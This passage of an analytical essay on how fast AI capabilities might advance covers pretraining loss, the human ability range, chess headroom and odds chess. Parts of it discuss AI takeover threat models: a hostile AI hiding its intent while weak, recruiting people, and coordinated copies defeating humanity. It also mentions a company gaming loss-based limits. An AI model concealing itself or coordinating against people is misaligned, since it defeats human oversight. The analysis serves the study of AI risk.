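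Research by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo cites, shows how this could work. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average about

1/(1 − p)

copies before someone gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy that is 10 copies, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. An improvement of a few percentage points matters little to a species that copies badly and a great deal to one that copies well.

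Ngo also doubted that the difficulty of selecting for group benefits is enough to explain why culture did not spread sooner. Animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite that difficulty, often beginning with help for relatives. If early forms of culture would have been even more valuable, they should have been able to spread in the same way.

His second set of doubts concerns developers. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks, a simple and powerful idea, for a long time after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Ngo suspects that people who had never seen a species with culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Modern methods may make such mistakes more likely, because the training process determines the details of a network and developers do not understand most of them. Developers can also select only for what they can measure. If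 they train on easily measured tasks and hope that general intelligence follows, they are in much the same position as evolution, which produced scientists by selecting for something else.

An idea found late could have a larger effect than the same idea found early, because developers would apply it with much more computing power. However, Ngo notes that people can fill in for whatever an AI is bad at, whereas an animal missing one essential ability dies. An AI's economic value may therefore rise smoothly even if its abilities don't.

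### Pope and the lost learning of animals

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, explained the human leap differently in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields. Pope starts from the fact that animals learn a lot in their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and their offspring inherit only genes. Learning is also vastly faster than genetic evolution. An animal that learned one small thing every second would learn almost 800 million things in 25 years, while selection might change its descendants' genes once in that time. Cumulative culture allowed people to keep what earlier generations had learned.

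On this account, humans leapt ahead because they gained a way to pass on knowledge that earlier animals lacked. AI training already has a way to do this, since developers train each model on what people have written and carry data, code and methods from one model to the next. Pope concludes that AI cannot repeat the human leap by gaining this ability, though it might improve quickly for other reasons.

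This seems right for pretraining, but Pope's argument is harder to apply to AI agents that work on long tasks. Much of what an agent learns during a task is still lost when the task ends, just as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way for thousands of agents to keep and combine these lessons, they would be passing on knowledge in a way that AI has hardly done so far. Pope's argument is therefore a reason to watch for that change more than for the next increase in model size.

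### Reasoning models as a test case

The arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, provides some evidence about these arguments. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to this method. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fitted three of four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

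The history of step-by-step reasoning in AI models partly supports both Ngo and Christiano. Researchers knew by 2022 that models do better when they work through a problem step by step, but developers took about two more years to build their training around it. So developers do sometimes leave a simple and powerful change unused for a while. But the result was a modest jump followed by a steeper, still fairly steady trend, which is much closer to what Christiano expected than to the change from apes to humans.

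The change also reached companies at different times. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running series of posts on the forum LessWrong, separates the index by company. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, and the company took the lead. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, when it caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, one later than the other. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Under either explanation, OpenAI's new kind of model gave it an advantage that lasted little more than a year.

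### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The index mixes many tests, and developers can train for some of them. Pretraining loss is closer to a direct measure of the underlying model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

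log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that this number is the best guide to AI progress. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, since a good predictor can store a file in less space by recording only what it fails to predict. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in modern AI are ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He published OpenAI's figures, which are usually kept secret, even though they help competitors judge where the company stands.

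The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts them into the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
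| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

GPT-4 failed many competition problems meant for school pupils. The later model produced new research in mathematics, yet its typical probability for the correct token was only seven percentage points higher. The same improvement looks far larger over a passage of 1,000 tokens, where a difference of 0.15 nats per token makes the correct text about 10^65 times as probable. Neither figure measures how much better the model is at mathematics.

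The loss has been falling much faster recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

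Part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was, with one clear drop in loss followed by a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the period's average rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

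In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for what happened next. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which arrived around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that backlog of research using all the computing power it had added in the meantime. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it.

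If gw is right, OpenAI's recent history looks a little like Christiano's account of the chimpanzee. One kind of improvement stalled while the company made progress by other means, and when it resumed, the postponed gains came close together. One company's backlog does not refute Christiano, who said this would not happen to AI research as a whole, but it does show that developers who constantly test for usefulness can still build up unused improvements.

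The measurements may also be unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits its set of test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not account for this. Mowshowitz himself thinks the acceleration is probably real.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

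Loss and general ability have not moved together. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's loss was almost flat while the Epoch index began to rise faster. Since February 2026 the loss has been falling several times faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching change in trend. Which years appear to contain the big steps in AI progress therefore depends on the measure.

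Reinforcement learning is probably the main reason for the mismatch. Developers carry it out after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not reflect it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' capabilities on measures such as Epoch's index but hardly changed their loss. Kaplan says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it because it misses much of what makes models capable.

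In a note that Techkoll summarises, METR's researchers suggest a more specific reason why loss and the indexes disagree. Models differ in how well they use additional output. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but one can write 50,000 tokens of reasoning in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again, while the other repeats itself after a page. The first will solve much harder problems. METR hypothesises that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their improvement came from better prediction and how much from better use of output.

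Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much ability grows without any change in loss. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and its release date:

index score = constant + a × log-perplexity + 6.9 × years

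Of two models with the same log-perplexity, the one released a year later would typically score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their improvement was unrelated to loss, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov found much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly eases the concern that OpenAI's figures reflect only a growing focus on code. He is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress.

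Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because log-perplexity is averaged over tokens and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign a paragraph the same probability, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 120 for each. If one model divides the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models look better than they should if the figures are compared without adjustment. Ivanov corrected for this in his own analysis, but others have to trust a company's figures or obtain the model.

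A company could also deliberately worsen its model's loss. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. A company using this exact trick would be caught, but subtler versions might be hard to detect.

### Aschenbrenner's school ages

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admitted that the comparison was highly imperfect. He expected "effective compute", which combines more computing power with more efficient algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold from 2023 to 2027, roughly as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought this should bring another jump as large as the one from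 preschooler to high-school student, and he found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

With about a year left, the forecast of rapid progress has held up well, and AI has produced new research in mathematics. But METR thought that even Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI research, so the prediction about researchers is still unresolved.

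At OpenAI, at least, progress came from a different source than the one Aschenbrenner emphasised. He treated larger and more efficient pretraining as the main source of the jump, with extra gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by letting it reason at length or use tools. But OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which in Aschenbrenner's terms is mostly unhobbling.

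Comparing models to students of a given age has also become less informative as models have improved. A student who can do research mathematics can usually handle ordinary office tasks too, yet none of the models Epoch tested on its own work met its standard for employees. No age or qualification describes this mix of strengths and weaknesses, so we can't tell from "one more jump of the same size" which abilities to expect.

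### Predicting what the next generation can do

Developers decide which models to call a new generation, so the names are a poor guide to how much capability has improved. In Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, a gain of 2.9 points in about four months. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, a larger gain of 4.8 points in about two months, even though the name changed only from 5 to 5.2.

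Measuring models by loss avoids the problem of names, but it provides no useful human reference point. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model that could do very little of people's work. By this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do a person's job or prove a theorem, so reaching the human score doesn't show that AI can replace scientists or overpower anyone.

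Developers can predict the loss itself quite well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with enough data it falls smoothly as a model grows:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters. A hundredfold increase, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, lowers it by about 30%. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a standard test.

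The programming forecast worked because smaller models could already solve some of the problems, which gave OpenAI a curve to extend. There is no such curve for an ability that no existing model has. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted by Davidmanheim). Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (reproduced by Mowshowitz). A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins, and it could be too high or too low.

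A developer in this position can test more often. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required the company to check for dangerous abilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold, without waiting for the next named model. Frequent testing makes a large surprise less likely if the tests cover the abilities that matter and are repeated after reinforcement learning. But fourfold steps may still be too large, because humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

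## The range of human ability and the room above it

If ability varies widely among people, an AI that improves steadily will take a long time to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of an excellent one, and people will have time to respond. If people are nearly equal in ability, AI could go from worse than almost everyone to better than everyone in weeks. How far ahead it could then get depends on the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance.

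### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He draws a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the last two close together. In everyday life, he writes, the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein. But both people have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end of the line for things like a computer the size of Jupiter.

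In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander supposes that AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone who spaces the milestones evenly would expect AI to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and of Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky's line is right, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

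But Yudkowsky's line shows how similar brains are in design, whereas Alexander's dates depend on how much work it takes to build an AI at each level. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that similarity in design is very weak evidence about the work required. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, though some have broken fuel tanks and barely crawl. Repairing one takes an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles per hour can't expect to catch up with the rocket cars that evening. Similarly, the cleverest people may just have fewer harmful mutations than others, and an engineer can't improve a machine by removing faults it never had. Grace adds that a dead brain looks much like a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long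 ago and didn't quickly go on to surpass those of living people.

Her argument doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Harmful mutations would make people differ whether minds were easy or hard to improve, so the differences are weak evidence either way. A second problem is that the drawing ranks every mind on one line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence need such a ranking, and the uneven abilities of current models make it doubtful that one exists.

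The evidence on performance, as opposed to brain design, favors Hofstadter. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, the research group Grace writes for, cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100.

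### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines needed to get from weak to excellent human performance.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best player | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best player | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to one of the best players | About 42 years (1952–1994) |
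| Classifying images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure is based on the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts from a 1957 program rated around 800, about the level of a beginner, and ends with Rybka, which reached 2902 in 2006, when Garry Kasparov was rated 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The 1957 rating is uncertain, but *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins with firmer data from 1984, when the best program on an ordinary computer was rated 1631, and finds that such programs passed the best humans by 2005.

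From 1957 to 2006, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, having improved on Rybka's rating by about 47 points a year. The pace changed little when programs passed the best humans, and nothing in the earlier record suggests that they moved through the human range unusually fast.

Progress in Go was less steady. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the whole crossing at more than 30 years, but programs covered the top of the range very quickly. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

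Language models have since crossed similarly wide ranges much faster. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates competitors with a formula much like Elo's. OpenAI measured GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 808, below almost nine in ten competitors, and o3, announced that December, at about 2,700, above 99.8% of them. The difference is nearly as many points as chess programs gained in 49 years. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university programming teams, where the best human team solved 11.

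The human range in programming contests is wide, but AI crossed it in well under two years. The time this takes depends on both how much people differ and how fast AI improves. The TasteVal results allow a similar estimate for AI research. If the least productive researcher is a tenth as efficient as the best, as in Shockley's laboratories, an AI would need almost four years to cross that range at the earlier rate, with its efficiency doubling every 14 months. At the rate since December 2025, with a doubling every three months, it would need ten months.

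These fast crossings are in work that a computer can check. On Epoch AI's own office work, even the best models still fell short. AI may cross the human range within a year in one kind of work and remain within it for a decade in another.

### Why machines spent so long near human level

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing, and the slow progress in chess puzzled him. Even if mutations explain why people differ, he expected the step from a mouse to an average person to be far larger than from an average person to Einstein. He considered several other explanations.

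People may be bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander imagined a child whose parents had locked her powerful gaming computer so that it ran only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needed a calculator, so she built one out of blocks, and it managed only a few operations per second. A weak chess player may be using a very powerful brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to use more of it directly. If so, the range of human ability should be wide at chess and mental arithmetic and narrow at things brains evolved to do. Alexander gave driving as a counterexample, because it uses ordinary vision and movement, yet he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

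Another possibility is that AI is rarely "at human level" in any one skill. A self-driving car may have much better reflexes than a person but much worse judgment about ice or animals on the road, and the average of the two may happen to fall inside the human range. Alexander was surprised that this would happen so often. A commenter on the essay plausibly suggested that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. Nobody holds contests in adding columns of numbers, where machines went from useless to unbeatable almost at once. The tasks in the table are therefore a biased sample that leaves out many of the fastest crossings of the human range.

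A second commenter attributed the slow progress to the algorithms. Early chess programs mainly searched through sequences of moves, and each additional step multiplied the number of positions to examine. If each step multiplies the work by six, which is about what efficient search achieves in chess, a computer a million times as powerful can search only about eight steps further. These programs therefore improve slowly even when hardware improves very fast. I think this best explains why chess programs took so long to cross the range of human ability, and it gives no reason to expect the same of systems that learn.

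Alexander thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee and continues at that pace, it reaches the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after 50, so it spends more than 37 years inside the human range. The scores are invented, and Alexander's only physical evidence is brain size, which he calls a very weak proxy.

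He thought the good news was that AI would take a long time to cross the human range in common sense or political skill, as it did in chess. The bad news was that intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, since evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

### The ceiling in chess

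Vinding, who thinks the main human advances over chimpanzees can't be repeated, also uses chess to argue against Yudkowsky's drawing. A beginner has a rating of around 300, about 2,500 points below the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding puts perfect play at around 3600, only about 700 points above Carlsen. If chess matched Yudkowsky's drawing, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen would be tiny compared with the gap between Carlsen and perfect play.

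The estimate of 3600 now looks too low. It matches the rating for perfect play in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, which comes from a model by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds software to detect cheating. The best engines were then rated 3200 or 3300. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. Taken at face value, that is 910 points above Carlsen's record, and he would be expected to score about half a point in a hundred games against it.

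But these ratings come from games between engines. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that taught itself to play, warns that there are too few rated games between people and computers to connect the engine and human scales accurately. Ratings also vary between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. The program is the same, so most of the 264-point difference probably comes from the variants and the pools of opponents. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* quotes a chatbot's summary of an argument by Frederic Friedel that an essentially unbeatable machine would rate roughly 4000 on the human scale.

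Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit, though a very loose one. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, every position offers three sensible moves of which at least one is perfect, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A player who picks among the three at random will play a perfect game, and so draw with a perfect opponent, with probability (1/3)^40. The player's expected score is therefore at least

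0.5 × (1/3)^40 ≈ 4 × 10^(−20)

In Elo's formula, this corresponds to a gap of about 7,750 points. Carlsen is better than the random player, so under these assumptions perfect play is at most that far above him.

The true figure is probably much nearer to 900 than to 7,750, because the best engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, which leaves little for a better player to gain. So although nobody has measured the headroom in chess, Vinding is probably right that the human range is wider.

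### Tasks with little room and tasks with much

Vinding admits that chess doesn't represent every ability. Noughts and crosses leaves no room above the best human play, and checkers leaves very little. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and the best human player of the twentieth century, Marion Tinsley, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years.

Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather has limited headroom for a different reason. Small errors in the initial measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every two days, then

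extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in the measurements)

Measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a million times as accurate by about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. A superintelligence might make forecasts with fewer resources and use the data better, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

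Mathematics is at the other extreme, and logicians can prove that it has no ceiling. Suppose a formula gave a limit on the length of each statement's shortest proof. A computer could then determine whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for all statements, so no such formula exists. However good a mathematician becomes, some theorems with short statements will remain out of reach.

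Recent results show that people were far from the limit on problems they care about, which the theorem doesn't show. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method had needed 49 since 1969. In 2026 AI systems settled problems that had been open for decades. The matrix multiplication improvement was only 2%, so a result can beat every human attempt for half a century and still be a small gain in practice.

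The room for improvement in engineering depends on how close existing machines are to physical limits. The best gas-fired power stations turn about 64% of the fuel's heat into electricity. If the gas burns at about 1,600 degrees Celsius, thermodynamics allows at most 84%, so even the most intelligent engineer could get only about a third more electricity from the same heat at that temperature. Computer chips, by contrast, use thousands of times the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. A brilliant AI engineer could therefore improve on human designs far more in computing than in gas-fired power.

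### Odds chess

In an odds game of chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the result shows how much material makes up for a given difference in skill. An even game between a human and a modern chess program is less informative because the human always loses.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. His rating was about 1100, which gave him a theoretical chance of one in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it played without its two bishops, it won about half the time. When it played without a rook, it beat him about 20 times in a row before he managed a draw, and he needed another 30 games to win one.

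He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a knight or bishop three, he began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and there were far fewer opportunities for tricks. He concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

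Stockfish was a weak test of this, though. A commenter in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong discussion of the essay, pointed out that Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it gives up most of its attacking chances when it is behind. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to exploit the opponent's weaknesses. Someone who chooses at random can't lose in the long run, but also never profits from an opponent who plays rock too often. Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network program, has versions that learned odds chess against imitations of human players, and they choose moves that people tend to answer badly.

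These versions do much better than Stockfish did. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the match with grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. The other results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

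| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time for the game | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
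| A rook | Strong players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Nakamura | A minute or so | Drew the match |

Of the grandmasters and masters who tried the queen-for-knight challenge, only Xiong came out ahead. In Jerusalem, where players had an extra rook and hours to think, nobody won a game with less than 97% accuracy, measured with Stockfish. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, estimates that at slow chess a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook and about 2600 with an extra knight.

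Humans did much better against Leela when they had more time to think. Kaufman calculates that Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones, a difference of about 600 points. Online results also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder handicap once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's speed and so play worse than usual. The players in Jerusalem were competing for prize money, which makes their results more reliable.

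How much extra material the weaker side needs also depends on how well the program models its opponent's mistakes. With two extra bishops, titotal, rated about 1100, broke even against Stockfish. With two extra knights, which are worth slightly less, Kaufman thinks an adult would need a rating of about 2000 to break even against Leela at slow chess. The comparison is rough because the players, time limits and pieces differ, but the gap of about 900 points suggests that a model of human mistakes can be worth several pawns. Elo ratings from even games between engines don't measure this skill, which may still have room to improve when ordinary chess has almost none.

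Extra material in chess is also worth less to players who can't use it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman values a knight at around a thousand rating points for a strong master but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon give away a piece anyway. If the same is true of conflict with an AI, humanity's advantage in factories and soldiers would help much only while people roughly understood what the AI was doing.

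### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose Black's moves by internet vote. Each pair of moves took about two days. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The crowd played far better than its average member could have. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old American champion Irina Krush, organized the suggestions and refutations that people posted into a single tree of analysis. Stronger grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The World's tenth move was a new one that Krush had found, and a few moves later many commentators thought the World's position was at least equal. Voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Three years earlier,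 Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted without such organization.

One game can't show how strong the organized crowd was, since even an equal player often loses with the black pieces. Both sides also had help, Kasparov from two other players and many voters from chess programs. The game still suggests that coordination can make up much of a large difference in skill, and that somebody has to recognize and combine the best ideas.

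### From the chessboard to civilization

A crowd gains little from its size in chess. Fifty thousand voters had to agree on one move, whereas fifty thousand scientists can work on different problems and build on whatever succeeds. The World's defeat is therefore weak evidence that one brilliant AI could outpace human research. Odds games are about winning a conflict, so they provide no evidence about the speed of science.

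Even as models of conflict, these games leave out much that matters. As titotal acknowledges, the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies, all of which help the more intelligent side. For example, an AI could recruit people from the opposing side, while Leela can't recruit its opponent's pieces. A reader replied to titotal that a hostile AI would also not reveal itself while it was weak, so humanity might never get to use its advantage. But humanity's advantage in resources could also be much larger than a queen, since an AI caught early would face the world's armed forces.

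The odds versions of Leela also practiced by training on huge numbers of games against imitations of people, and by December 2025 they had played over a million games online. An AI could learn about people from what they write and do, but it could not rehearse a takeover a million times. If its first attempt failed, people might switch it off.

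## Many fast copies in place of greater intelligence

Some writers think AI could overtake civilization without being smarter than a very capable person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AI of that ability could immediately run a huge number of copies, each of which might work faster than a person. In Bostrom's terms, these copies would exceed people in speed and collective ability but not in quality of intelligence.

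### From one trained model to a population

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the number of copies in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

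This is enough computing power to run 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky concludes that AIs with skills no better than a human's could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it.

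He took both inputs from the early end of a report's very wide range of estimates for future AI. The result depends only on their ratio, so if training took a hundredth as much computation, there would be three million copies.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to research. He began with the tens of millions of advanced chips that factories could make each year. An AI as efficient as a human mind could work on each chip for all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person. Shulman thinks each chip might do the work of 40 existing workers, which would expand the workforce developing AI from tens of thousands to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Longer hours explain a factor of four, so the remaining factor of ten has to come from skill and focus. Shulman points out that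 the best professionals already earn many times the average.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman compares Japan with Singapore. Japan has a much larger economy because it has many times as many people, and they don't need to be cleverer than Singaporeans. Copying AI workers and their machines would expand output in the same way, so his argument doesn't assume that minds can go far beyond the human range.

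Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Their economy doubles every month or so, and their era may last only one or two calendar years, which the ems experience as a thousand years or more. The ems outpace humanity without having to fight it, and humans stop working and live on their investments.

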